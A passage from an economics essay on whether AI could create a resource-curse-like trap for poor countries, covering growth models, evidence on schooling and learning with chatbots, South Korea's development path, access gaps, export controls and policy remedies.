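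Governments would also pay more interest. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* points out that public debt is already high in much of the developing world. If a government owes 50 percent of GDP and its interest rate rises by two percentage points, it will pay an extra 1 percent of GDP a year once it has refinanced all its debt. The extra cost would be lower for the poorest countries, because they owe much of their debt to lenders such as the World Bank that charge below-market rates.

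Some people in poor countries would gain, because they could earn more by investing abroad. Their profits would count toward the country's income but not its GDP, so GDP would fall by more than income. Workers would have fewer machines to work with and would probably earn less.

So far there is little sign of a large effect. Goldman Sachs estimates, as mentioned earlier, that AI companies' borrowing has hardly raised interest rates even for other American companies. Rates could plausibly rise much more if growth in rich countries reaches even 5 percent, because savers would want a higher return before lending anywhere else. A poor country would pay these higher rates whether or not it used AI.

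The trap also depends on robots being able to do physical work. Coefficient Giving concedes that if AI could do only office work, poor countries could specialize in physical goods and the argument would matter much less. The Heckscher-Ohlin example describes this case, in which workers who sew or build become more valuable. Poor countries might therefore do well while AI replaces mainly office workers, then lose that advantage once robots can sew and build cheaply. Latham-Proença expects them to gain little even in the first period, because a country such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo needs roads, trucks and medicine more than consultants.

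### Robots and global simulations

An earlier paper with some of the same ideas, *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022), models a rich country and a poor one that differ only in overall productivity. It treats AI as robots that can do most human work. The rich country has higher wages, so it uses more robots from the start and gains more when they improve.

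If investors can move their money freely, they shift it to the rich country to buy robots, and the poor country's GDP falls for a time. The loss can be permanent in a version of the model where robots replace only unskilled workers. The goods those workers make become cheaper on world markets, which hurts a country that exports them. This is nearly the reverse of the Heckscher-Ohlin example, where AI replaced skilled workers and the South's wages rose.

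Large simulations of the world economy predict smaller effects and no general loss for poor countries. Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published one in 2025 that accounts for each country's industries, readiness to use AI and access to it. They found that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation reduced the difference but did not remove it.

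The World Trade Organization (WTO) also published simulations through 2040 in a 2025 report. In the scenario with uneven adoption, AI raised incomes by about 14 percent in high-income economies and 8 percent in low-income ones. If poorer countries halved their gap in digital infrastructure and used AI more widely, the gain for low-income economies rose to about 15 percent.

Other research reaches similar conclusions about the near future. The Bank for International Settlements' *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* finds that AI most benefits industries with many skilled workers and countries with good digital infrastructure. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), from the OECD, warns that poorer countries could gain less because they have few knowledge-intensive services. Coefficient Giving cites an IMF scenario in which widespread adoption raises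 GDP in sub-Saharan Africa by about 4 percent over ten years.

These gains are much smaller than Latham-Proença's because, in the simulations, machines never take over nearly all work. The simulated gains may be too low, since AI has been improving quickly. But GDP can rise slowly even when the technology improves fast, especially in a country where most people farm.

### Losing income and falling behind

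The models mostly agree that poor countries will fall further behind, but only some of them predict a loss of income:

| Model | Poor countries' income compared with no AI | Gap with rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| Heckscher-Ohlin example, the North owns nearly all AI | Higher | Wider |
| Heckscher-Ohlin example, AI sells at cost | Much higher | Narrower |
| Latham-Proença's equations | The same for ten years, then higher | Wider |
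| Latham-Proença's poverty trap | Unclear, because he gives no figures | Wider |
| Alonso and colleagues, robots replace all kinds of workers | Lower for a time if capital can move | Wider |
| Alonso and colleagues, robots replace only unskilled workers | May be permanently lower | Wider |
| IMF simulation | Higher | Wider |
| WTO simulation, uneven adoption | Higher | Wider |

In the two cases where income falls, rich countries' use of robots either leads investors to move their money to rich countries or lowers the prices of poor countries' exports. No case has a poor country losing because it bought AI itself. Athey and Scott Morton's model, discussed earlier, allows such a loss, but only when a foreign supplier has enough market power to keep much of the savings.

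### Learning and institutions

These models are of little use for judging whether buying AI could damage a country's ability to grow, because most of them assume that it doesn't. The Heckscher-Ohlin example keeps the number of skilled workers fixed, even though AI eliminates the extra pay for skilled work, which would leave young people no financial reason to study for it. Latham-Proença assumes that AI adds to a country's ordinary growth and never reduces it.

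This omission matters more when the predicted gain from AI is small. In the IMF scenario for sub-Saharan Africa, AI raises GDP by 4 percent over ten years. If relying on AI made people learn less, and this slowed other growth by 0.4 percentage points a year, the whole gain would disappear. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, lost learning would have to slow growth by about four percentage points a year for 25 years to cancel the gain. That is more than the 2.5 percent annual growth he expects in these countries without AI.

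So the worry about learning is most serious if AI turns out to be moderately useful. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) could help study this worry because it models how companies behind the technological frontier adopt new techniques and includes absorptive capacity. A model of AI would also have to let that capacity shrink when people stop practicing a skill.

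The models also leave out governments. Latham-Proença acknowledges leaving out political responses, and none of the models includes a ruler who cares less about people once machines can do their work, which is the danger Rethink Priorities describes. Even ordinary corruption could make a large difference. If a president gave a friend the only license to import robots and the friend doubled their price, the delay in Latham-Proença's formula would grow by three years, because that is how long the cost of robots takes to halve. At the growth rates in his central scenario, those three years would eventually leave the country about 38 percent poorer than it would be without the license.

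## Whether buying intelligence weakens a country's ability to learn and innovate

The argument that buying AI could weaken a country's ability to learn and innovate rests on the claims that countries build skills and firms because they need to innovate, and that cheap intelligence removes this need. Economic models mostly leave out both claims.

### Oil and schooling

An oil state can pay foreigners for skills its own people lack, so it might neglect its schools. Gylfason (2000), in *Natural Resources, Education and Economic Development*, compared about 90 countries by the share of their national wealth that was natural capital, such as land and minerals. Where this share was five percentage points higher, secondary school enrollment was about ten points lower, and girls could expect about a year less of schooling. Gylfason thinks resource wealth gives countries a false sense of security,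 while those without it have "a smaller margin for error". He attributes almost half of the link between resources and slow growth to education, though his rounded figures give closer to 40 percent.

Gylfason's measure has a problem because national wealth includes the value of people's skills. Suppose two countries each have natural capital worth 20 and buildings and machines worth 30. One has skills worth 50, and the other, which built fewer schools, has skills worth 30. Natural capital is 20 percent of wealth in the first country and 25 percent in the second, and the whole difference comes from schooling. Gylfason admits some bias but considers it minor, because other measures, such as the share of workers in farming, fishing and mining, give similar results. But that share is also high in countries that have failed to develop other sectors.

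*Natural Resource Abundance and Human Capital Accumulation* (Stijns, 2001) found that mineral wealth was associated with more education in 102 countries between 1970 and 1999. An extra dollar of resource rent led to five cents more spending on education per year. *Mineral wealth and human capital accumulation* (Stijns, 2009) estimated that moving from the bottom quarter of countries to the top quarter in underground wealth per person reduces female illiteracy by about 12 percent.

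*The effects of natural resources on human capital accumulation*, a survey by Mousavi and Clark (2021), found that most studies support Gylfason's view. But many of those studies compare countries with equal GDP, the problem mentioned earlier. Both sides could be partly right, since Brookings' *Are natural resources a curse, a blessing, or a double-edged sword?* found that across more than 100 countries, resources helped education directly but harmed it indirectly by weakening institutions.

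Stijns found that countries with resource revenue educated more people. A country that buys AI gets no such revenue to spend on schools, so it can't expect the same benefit. But his results also count against the argument that countries with easy money educate fewer people because they have less need to.

Resource wealth can also change what people study. Ebeke, Omgba and Laajaj (2012), in *On the allocation of talented people in developing countries*, examined 69 developing countries from 2000 to 2008. They took the percentage of students in social sciences, business and law and subtracted the percentage in engineering, manufacturing and construction. An extra percentage point of GDP in oil rents changed this gap by

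-5.31 + 9.31 × V

where V runs from 0 in the best-governed countries to 1 in the worst. At a V of 0.3, the gap moves 2.5 points toward engineering. At 0.8, it moves 2.1 points toward law and business. The oil industry needs engineers, but where governance is bad, a law or business degree gives better access to the oil money.

These estimates are too large to take literally, because some oil states have rents of 30 percent of GDP. When Ebeke and colleagues used governance scores from 2000 instead of averages for the whole period, the effect at 0.8 fell to 1.3 points.

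Buying AI does not create rents as selling oil does, but it could still push talented people into rent seeking if it lowers the pay of engineers and programmers. The best careers left may then be those that the law or good connections protect, such as notary or customs official. This is speculation, but it requires only that AI compete with engineers more than with customs officials.

### Whether need makes people innovate

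When the American Civil War cut off most of Britain's American cotton, British inventors patented many more machines for processing Indian cotton, which was harder to clean. W. Walker Hanlon documented this in his 2015 study *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*. But Britain already had some of the world's best textile engineers, so the shortage redirected their skills rather than creating them.

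Réka Juhász (2018) found better evidence that cheap imports can stop people from learning. During the Napoleonic Wars, a blockade protected some parts of France from British cotton yarn more than others. The better-protected regions built more mills for mechanized spinning, and they were still ahead in spinning decades later.

However, the French mills used spinning technology pioneered in Britain. The blockade kept out British yarn, but the French could still copy British machines. AI can resemble either the yarn or the machines. A ministry that pays for a finished bridge design from a foreign model is buying something like yarn. An engineering company whose staff use the model to design bridges they could not have designed before has acquired something more like a spinning machine.

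People can also find new needs while using AI. Björkegren describes Kenyan entrepreneurs who developed ways to run AI models on devices because their internet connections were unreliable. Their techniques are now in demand around the world.

### Growing with other people's inventions

The strongest objection to the argument is that countries have never needed to invent much to catch up. Wolfgang Keller concluded in a 2004 survey that foreign technology accounts for 90 percent or more of productivity growth in most countries, so if buying foreign knowledge were a curse, nearly every country would suffer from it.

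Still, countries differ greatly in what they do with the same technology. Around 1910, cotton mills across the world could buy the same British machines. Gregory Clark calculated that one worker in New England did as much as nearly six in India, China or Japan. Over the next three decades, output per worker rose rapidly in Japanese mills and hardly at all in Indian ones.

Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps offered an explanation in 1966: educated people are quicker to adopt new techniques. In their model, the technology a country uses grows at the rate

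g = Φ × (T - A) / A

where A is the level of technology in use, T is the best available in the world, and Φ is a number that rises with education. A country far behind has more to copy, so it can grow faster. If its technology is at a fifth of the world's best level, (T - A) / A is 4, and a Φ of 2 percent gives growth of 8 percent a year.

Growth slows as the country gets closer. If the best technology improves at a steady rate λ, the country eventually improves at that rate too, and its level settles at

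A / T = Φ / (Φ + λ)

| Speed of adoption (Φ) | Country's level if the best technology improves 2% a year | If it improves 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% of the best | 17% |
| 2% | 50% | 29% |
| 4% | 67% | 44% |

Suppose AI speeds up improvement in the best technology from 2 to 5 percent a year, but a country that relies on AI learns less, so its Φ falls from 4 to 2 percent. The country's technology falls from 67 to 29 percent of the best level, but it eventually grows at 5 percent a year instead of 2, so in the long run the country is richer than if AI had never existed.

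If the same country refused AI while others used it, and this kept its Φ at 4 percent, it would settle at 44 percent. Relying on AI would then leave its technology level about a third lower. But AI can also raise Φ by helping people understand and install foreign techniques. If AI doubled both Φ and λ, the country would keep its relative position and grow twice as fast.

Very low education may be more dangerous than this model implies. Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel (2005) found that the data better fit a version in which a country below a threshold level of education keeps falling further behind. They identified 27 countries below that threshold in 1960. Over the next 35 years, productivity grew more slowly in 22 of them than in the United States.

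Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained in 1990 why companies can't simply buy the ability to use new knowledge, which they called absorptive capacity. It depends on what a company already knows, and much of this ability comes from doing research and production. A company that stops doing its own research therefore gets worse at using other people's. In a fast-moving field it may never recover, because it no longer notices the discoveries it needs to learn about.

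Cohen and Levinthal's argument is a serious reason to worry about relying on AI, because a company that buys all its answers has few chances to build knowledge. But they were writing about outside knowledge that people had to work out for themselves. AI can explain a foreign patent to a beginner in their own language, although somebody still has to know which patent to ask about and notice when the answer does not suit the factory.

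### South Korea's route from licenses to research

South Korea spent less than half a percent of its GDP on research and development in 1970 and now spends about 5 percent. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2024* uses South Korea as an example for developing countries. It recommends that the poorest countries concentrate on investment, that lower-middle-income countries also bring in foreign technology and spread it through their economies ("infusion"), and that upper-middle-income countries then add innovation.

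Samsung followed much the same sequence. It learned to make televisions with technology licensed from the Japanese companies Sanyo and NEC. As it grew, it needed more engineers and managers, and the government expanded universities to supply them. Licensing technology increased the demand for skills because the licenses only provided instructions, and Koreans still had to make the televisions. If AI had designed the televisions and run the production line, Samsung would have needed fewer engineers.

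Later, need became an important reason to learn. When Samsung wanted to make memory chips in the early 1980s, the leading producers refused to license their designs, according to Linsu Kim's history of Korean technology, *Imitation to Innovation*. Samsung bought a design from Micron, then a small American company, and set up its own research teams. In 1994 it became the first company to develop a 256-megabit memory chip.

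Hyundai built its early cars with Mitsubishi engines, then began developing its own. Lee Hyun-soon, who led the project, has said that Mitsubishi offered to halve its royalties if Hyundai gave up. Hyundai refused and introduced its first engine in 1991. Accepting would have saved money immediately but left Hyundai dependent on Mitsubishi. A country faces a similar choice if a foreign AI company offers it engineering for less than it would cost to train its own engineers.

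Korea's experience therefore supports part of the argument about need. Its companies did more research partly because foreign suppliers withheld the best technology, and a supplier that sells its newest AI cheaply to everyone would remove that pressure. But the refusals helped only because Samsung and Hyundai had spent years employing people to use borrowed technology. Many companies elsewhere bought foreign licenses and never progressed beyond using the licensed technology.

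Government also mattered. Rethink Priorities cites research by the sociologist Peter Evans, who found that officials in South Korea and Taiwan worked closely with businesses without being controlled by them. That combination took decades to build, and it is not obvious that AI would speed up the process.

Borrowing technology seems to lead to innovation when local people do the hard part of using it and competition forces them to improve, but to replace innovation when the supplier does the hard part. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* makes a similar distinction for AI. It recommends that countries start by adopting existing tools, but says the biggest benefits will come from adapting them to local languages, institutions and data.

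AI is spreading quickly. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet took 20, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But people can use a technology widely without becoming much more productive. Mobile money reduced poverty in East Africa and helped families through hard times, though Rethink Priorities reports much weaker evidence that it raised productivity across the economy.

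### Experiments on pupils and students

Trials in schools and universities directly test whether people learn less when AI can do the work. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the best-known trials, which gave Turkish high school pupils GPT-4, now an old model, for math practice. Nearly 1,000 pupils took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

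An ordinary chatbot raised grades on the practice problems by 48 percent. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions raised them by 127 percent. When the pupils then worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17 percent lower than pupils who had never had AI. Those who had used the hint version mostly avoided this loss.

A World Bank trial in Nigeria also used GPT-4, with better results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (Martin De Simone and colleagues, 2025) evaluated six weeks of after-school English classes in which teachers guided pupils in using Microsoft Copilot. English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. But the comparison group had no after-school classes, so some of the gain probably came from extra time with a teacher.

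A newer trial in Sierra Leone avoided this problem, because pupils used AI (Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3.0 Pro) during half of their normal math lessons. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations after eight weeks of lessons, among 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. With so few classrooms, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was evaluating its own product, although an outside organization wrote and administered the tests.

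Stronger pupils in Sierra Leone gained more. The results imply that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. AI that helps the best pupils most could still increase a country's supply of engineers, but it would do little for the many pupils who are behind.

Both African trials had teachers in charge. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), students with access to AI decided for themselves how to use it. The 211 American undergraduates had 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and one group could use AI, mostly GPT-4o. This group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterward and 0.21 higher a week later, both times without AI.

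Most students who used AI asked it to explain things. About 9 percent of users had it do the work for them, and graders rated their essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, their advantage had disappeared. These students chose how to use AI, so they may already have been different from the others. But Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly steered learners toward different uses of the same tool. In four of them, steering learners away from having AI do the work raised their later scores.

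The time limit may have made AI look better than it would at home, where students can use it to finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on math students.

The largest of these trials covered 7,200 students at 19 universities from spring 2025 to spring 2026. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to build AI tools for their own courses and randomly chose which classes got the tools a term earlier. Most instructors made students attempt a problem before they could see an answer. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Some of this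 gain could have come from instructors teaching better because they had redesigned their courses.

| Trial | AI model | Effect on work done without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, ordinary chatbot | GPT-4 | Grades 17% lower |
| Turkey, chatbot that gave hints | GPT-4 | Little or no loss |
| Nigeria, after-school classes | GPT-4 | +0.23 standard deviations |
| American undergraduates, free use | Mostly GPT-4o | +0.21 after a week |
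| Sierra Leone, normal lessons | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro | +0.26 |
| 19 universities, tools built by instructors | Various | +0.26 to +0.32 |

These differences depend more on whether the learner or the AI does the thinking than on the age of the model, since GPT-4 was used in both the study with the worst result and some of those with good ones. Newer models can explain more and do more of the learner's work, so they are probably better tutors and more tempting shortcuts.

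Teachers, too, can be tempted to rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a study covered by FutureEd, describes a 2025 experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in Turkey. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the earlier Turkish trial, thinks teachers may have used AI to produce lesson plans and homework with little thought of their own. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, teachers said Gemini had shown them new ways to teach familiar topics.

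### Experiments on businesses and workers

Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4. Among the 640 owners in the experiment, access to the adviser had no clear effect on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing well performed about 15 percent better, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse.

The successful owners seem to have been better at choosing advice that suited their business, while the others more often followed generic suggestions such as cutting prices. If so, cheap advice made good judgment more valuable. A newer model might prompt owners for more details about their business before giving advice, which could help the weaker owners most.

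Results on whether workers learn from using AI are mixed. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI averaged 50 percent on a test afterward, compared with 67 percent for those who did not. Contractor and Reyes cite two other 2026 studies. In one, David Autor and colleagues found that practicing with an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later work without it, but not junior lawyers' work. In the other, Guillermo Cruces and colleagues found that adults with less education kept some of their gains from AI after losing access to it.

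The result for junior lawyers is worrying for countries because today's juniors are supposed to become the experts who supervise AI later. Suppose an engineer takes 10 years to become an expert and then works for another 30. If a country stopped taking on new trainee engineers today, its number of experts would hold steady for 10 years as people already in training qualified, so statistics on experienced engineers would not show the problem. Over the next 15 years, the number would fall by half.

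### From individuals to countries

Trials measure how much people learn once they are in a class or a job. AI could have a larger effect on how many people choose to study a subject. Suppose 100 people a year train as engineers. AI tutoring then makes each student 10 percent better, but AI also lowers engineers' expected pay, so only 70 people enroll. The country gets the equivalent of 77 engineers instead of 100, even though a trial of the tutoring would find a benefit.

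Individual gains and losses also don't simply add up to a national effect. If a Kenyan shop earns 15 percent more by attracting its neighbor's customers, national income may not change. A country could also do better than the people in a trial. Turkish pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did worse than classmates who practiced with textbooks and notes, but pupils in a village without a qualified math teacher might do better with the same chatbot than with nothing.

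People can also lose a skill without becoming poorer. Calculators have made many people worse at long division, and few of them suffer for it. The loss matters if people need the skill in order to learn something else, to check the machine's work, or to manage when the machine is unavailable.

Much of what a country knows also spreads when people change jobs. In 1979 the Bangladeshi company Desh sent 130 employees to South Korea to learn to make clothes at a Daewoo factory. Within a few years, 115 of them had left Desh, many to start or join other garment companies, and clothing became Bangladesh's main export. The knowledge in a rented AI model doesn't spread this way, but competitors can rent the same model, so useful knowledge might spread even faster than it did in Bangladesh, at least if it is the kind of knowledge that AI has.

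Experiments on individuals would miss the people who never enroll and the companies that nobody starts. Researchers would have to follow whole regions or industries for many years to find those effects.

### If AI does the innovating

The case for learning is weaker if AI can do most research and engineering by itself. In Nelson and Phelps's model, the speed of adoption would then depend less on education. A country with few engineers might adopt new techniques almost as quickly as one with many, though it would still be limited by whatever AI could not supply.

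A country that buys intelligence would still need local data. An AI model can contain a great deal of information about farming in general, but not how acidic the soil is in a district where nobody has measured it. The World Bank lists data in local languages among the things developing countries lack. Björkegren argues that governments will have to push markets, clinics and schools to keep digital records. AI could make this cheaper by turning handwritten notes into data, but only where people have written notes.

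People also have to trust the advice. Rethink Priorities notes that farmers often turn down new techniques because they distrust them or because the risk is too great. A family that could go hungry after one bad harvest has good reason to be wary of an AI's advice, even if it is usually right. About 90 percent of Kenyans settle disputes outside the formal justice system, according to Björkegren, so AI could help many people who never see a lawyer. But both sides would have to accept the outcome, and someone would have to be responsible for mistakes.

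The way work is organized may take the longest to change. Electric motors were available to American factories in the 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David found that the large gains in productivity came only in the 1920s, after companies had redesigned their factories around the motors. AI can draw up a plan for reorganizing a hospital or a tax office, but two departments may still refuse to share their records.

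People will still have to make some judgments even if AI becomes better at engineering than any engineer. AI may be able to predict what a dam would do to a valley, but the people who live there have to decide whether they want the dam. Until AI is more reliable than engineers, a country also needs experts who can notice when a design is wrong.

If AI eventually does nearly all innovation well, a country that has stopped training engineers may lose little, since engineering skills will have lost much of their value everywhere. A country is hurt most by not learning while AI is good enough to discourage people from studying but not good enough to replace the skills they would have learned. Nobody knows how long that period will last, and an 18-year-old who begins an engineering degree now could still be working in the 2070s.

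## What governments can do about access, ownership and revenue

Governments have to decide now how much AI to buy, from whom, and how to pay for it, without knowing how long human engineers will stay useful. Most people in the poorest countries have not yet used AI.

### Who has access now

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* gives the share of internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025:

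| Countries | Share of internet users |
|---|---|
| High-income | 25% |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% |
| Low-income | 0.7% |

Only about a fifth of people in low-income countries use the internet, so roughly one person in 700 there used ChatGPT, compared with more than one in five in high-income countries. Use has surely grown since these figures were collected, and they leave out other chatbots.

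The gap in AI use between countries is smaller among companies. In a 2026 survey, about a fifth of small companies in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the survey covered only formal companies with at least five workers, and more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

Companies that didn't use AI most often said they knew too little about it or it cost too much. A chatbot subscription commonly costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. That is about 0.3 percent of output per person in the United States and more than a third in Malawi. Free versions exist, and a service that many people share can be very cheap. Rori, a math tutor that Ghanaian pupils use by text message on basic phones, costs about $5 per pupil.

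Language is another obstacle, because developers train most models on text in a few languages. But Lelapa AI trained a smaller model, InkubaLM, on five African languages, and the World Bank reports that regional models sometimes beat the largest global ones in local languages.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading models. This delay matters little to a clinic that still keeps its records on paper, but a software exporter could lose a contract because of it. The bigger worry is that companies may stop releasing open-weight models. The share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

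### When a supplier cuts off access

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department worried that users could get around the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. The order applied even to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

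| Date in 2026 | Who lost or regained access |
|---|---|
| June 12 | All customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 26 | Selected US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 again |
| July 1 | Users worldwide could use Fable 5 again, after the department lifted the controls on both models |

Customers had almost no warning. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and the company complied the same day. Lawyers had little reason to expect it either, because the department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

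The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept working. But DW reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. A customer that had switched from one American company to another would still have depended on the US government.

A second US rule, which took effect on November 19, controls chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two parts that matter here:

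- A data center anywhere in the world needs a license for advanced chips if it uses them to supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose parent is based there.
- Sellers need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the user is an American company.

The first part is aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, but the embargoed countries also include the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Myanmar. It does not stop a Congolese student from using a chatbot. The second part makes it harder for a Brazilian company to own advanced chips than for an American company to install them in Brazil, so it pushes Brazilians toward renting. The rule could also affect countries it doesn't name, because Chinese companies release many of the best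 open-weight models and may release fewer if they can't rent enough chips.

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut production and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands. Oil companies sent those two countries oil from elsewhere, so the embargo did not single them out, and the price rose for every importer. An AI embargo would probably hurt only the targeted country, because a supplier can block that country's users within hours while everyone else pays the same price as before.

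An AI model is much easier to replace than oil. Country B, in the earlier example, saved $900 million a year by using AI instead of foreign experts. If it lost access to all AI for 19 days and went back to those experts, the switch would cost it about $47 million, or 5 percent of a year's savings. The risk of a short interruption is therefore a poor reason to go without AI. A long interruption would do more harm, especially in a country like Country C, whose own experts might have retired by then.

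After 1973, rich oil importers agreed to keep reserves equal to 90 days of imports. The closest equivalent for AI is an open-weight model that a government has already downloaded, tested and connected to its important services. A model doesn't get used up as oil does, and storing one costs almost nothing. But the chips to run it are expensive and can wear out during an embargo.

### Remedies that worked for oil

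Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests only abroad, and the government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund a year. This limits Dutch disease and protects the budget from swings in the oil price. Norway also benefited from having good institutions before it found oil.

A country that only buys AI has no AI rents to save. It could save other income, but it would need a lot of it. To pay each person $100 a year at Norway's rate of 3 percent, a fund needs about $3,300 per person. For a country with an income of $1,000 per person, that is more than three years of national income. If its government also has debts at 8 percent interest, paying them off would bring a better and safer return than most funds could offer.

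Alaska invests part of its oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2025, each eligible resident got $1,000. Residents notice when the payment shrinks, which makes it harder for politicians to spend the money quietly. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian proposed similar payments for Nigeria, whose oil revenue had come to roughly $100 per person per year.

In a country that buys AI, cheaper services already work somewhat like a dividend, because patients, builders and shopkeepers save money without a government payment. But the savings are shared less equally than Alaska's checks, since people who can't afford a phone get little. A government could tax those who gain and pay everyone a dividend, but it would then be redistributing ordinary income.

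Some economists want oil governments to hand out their revenue and then tax part of it back, so that people have a reason to watch how officials spend it. Jonathan Weigel (2020) found some evidence for this idea in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which collects very little tax. He studied a property tax campaign that the government ran in some neighborhoods of the city of Kananga but not others. People in the taxed neighborhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or send it an evaluation.

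Countries without AI rents already depend on taxpayers, so their task is to keep that dependence as AI replaces taxed work. Ross found that even in oil states, taxes explain only a small part of oil's effect on democracy.

Of the remedies for the resource curse, diversification applies best to AI, because it doesn't depend on having rents. Indonesia spent oil money on roads, schools and fertilizer in the 1970s, then devalued its currency to help manufacturers export. The Philippines has a similar reason to develop exports other than call centers, but it would have to choose industries that AI won't automate next, without oil money like Indonesia's to pay for mistakes.

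### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank recommends that countries first adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them, and then advance the technology with leading models of their own. This sequence addresses the dangers that AI will be of little use where records and skills are scarce, and that people will learn nothing from using it.

Its examples show why adopting AI is not enough. An AI tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned from medical practice in rich countries. Another tool, which checks eye photographs for diabetic damage, rejected more than 20 percent of nurses' images because the clinics' lighting differed from the lighting in its training images. Somebody has to find and fix such problems, and local programmers and nurses can learn a great deal by doing so.

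Adapting a model is far cheaper than building a leading one. Five American companies expect to invest about $775 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. That is more than Argentina's annual output. But adoption can still be expensive for a poor country that has to supply electricity first. About a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable power, and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) mentions a program to bring electricity to 300 million people in the region by 2030.

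The strongest objection to this advice is that most of it would be just as good without AI. Governments have known for decades that they need power stations and schools, and those that failed to build them may fail again. Of the 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by June 2026.

Even countries that follow the advice may not keep up. In the Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. Developing countries would gain, but their growth lead over advanced economies would shrink from 2.9 to 1.3 percentage points.

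### Paying for data centers and national models

David Grigorian, writing for the Center for Global Development, warns that governments with high debts can't afford costly industrial policies for AI and often measure the costs badly. A tax break for a data center, for example, doesn't appear in the budget as spending. He recommends better governance and a business environment in which companies can use AI.

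Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, used a model of 85 countries to test one popular policy, turning cheap electricity into exports of computing power. He finds that several developing countries can produce computing power cheaply, but few of them become competitive exporters. Production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries, because chips are the largest cost and sell at world prices. Suppose a country can supply for $88 what costs its rivals $100. If higher borrowing costs add $7 and customers want a $5 discount because they don't trust its courts, the country loses its entire $12 advantage.

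Some governments want their own AI for security reasons, even at a loss. Owning a data center would not have helped much in June if the center ran an American company's model. A national model still needs foreign chips. The World Bank thinks full independence is unrealistic and suggests combining open models with data centers that several neighboring countries share.

The best argument against Grigorian's caution is the experience of South Korea, which supported industries that looked unpromising and learned from them. Those industries employed and trained many people, while a subsidized data center employs few. A government that wants its country to learn in this way would do better to subsidize companies that adapt AI for local hospitals or factories.

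### Shares in AI companies

If AI rents go to foreign companies, a country could buy shares in those companies. Norway already does this, since its oil fund's largest holdings include Nvidia and Microsoft. The shares would also work as insurance, because they should do best if AI companies become extremely profitable, perhaps by taking over the work that poorer countries used to export.

The obstacle is that poor countries can't afford enough shares. Suppose a country has 50 million people and an income of $1,000 per person, and its government spends 1 percent of national income on shares each year for ten years. It buys $5 billion of shares, or $100 per person. If their value rises fivefold, the fund is worth $500 per person and can pay each person $15 a year at Norway's 3 percent rate. This would help, but it is far too little to keep the gap with rich countries from widening. In the earlier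 Heckscher-Ohlin example, preventing that could require poorer countries to own two-thirds of the AI.

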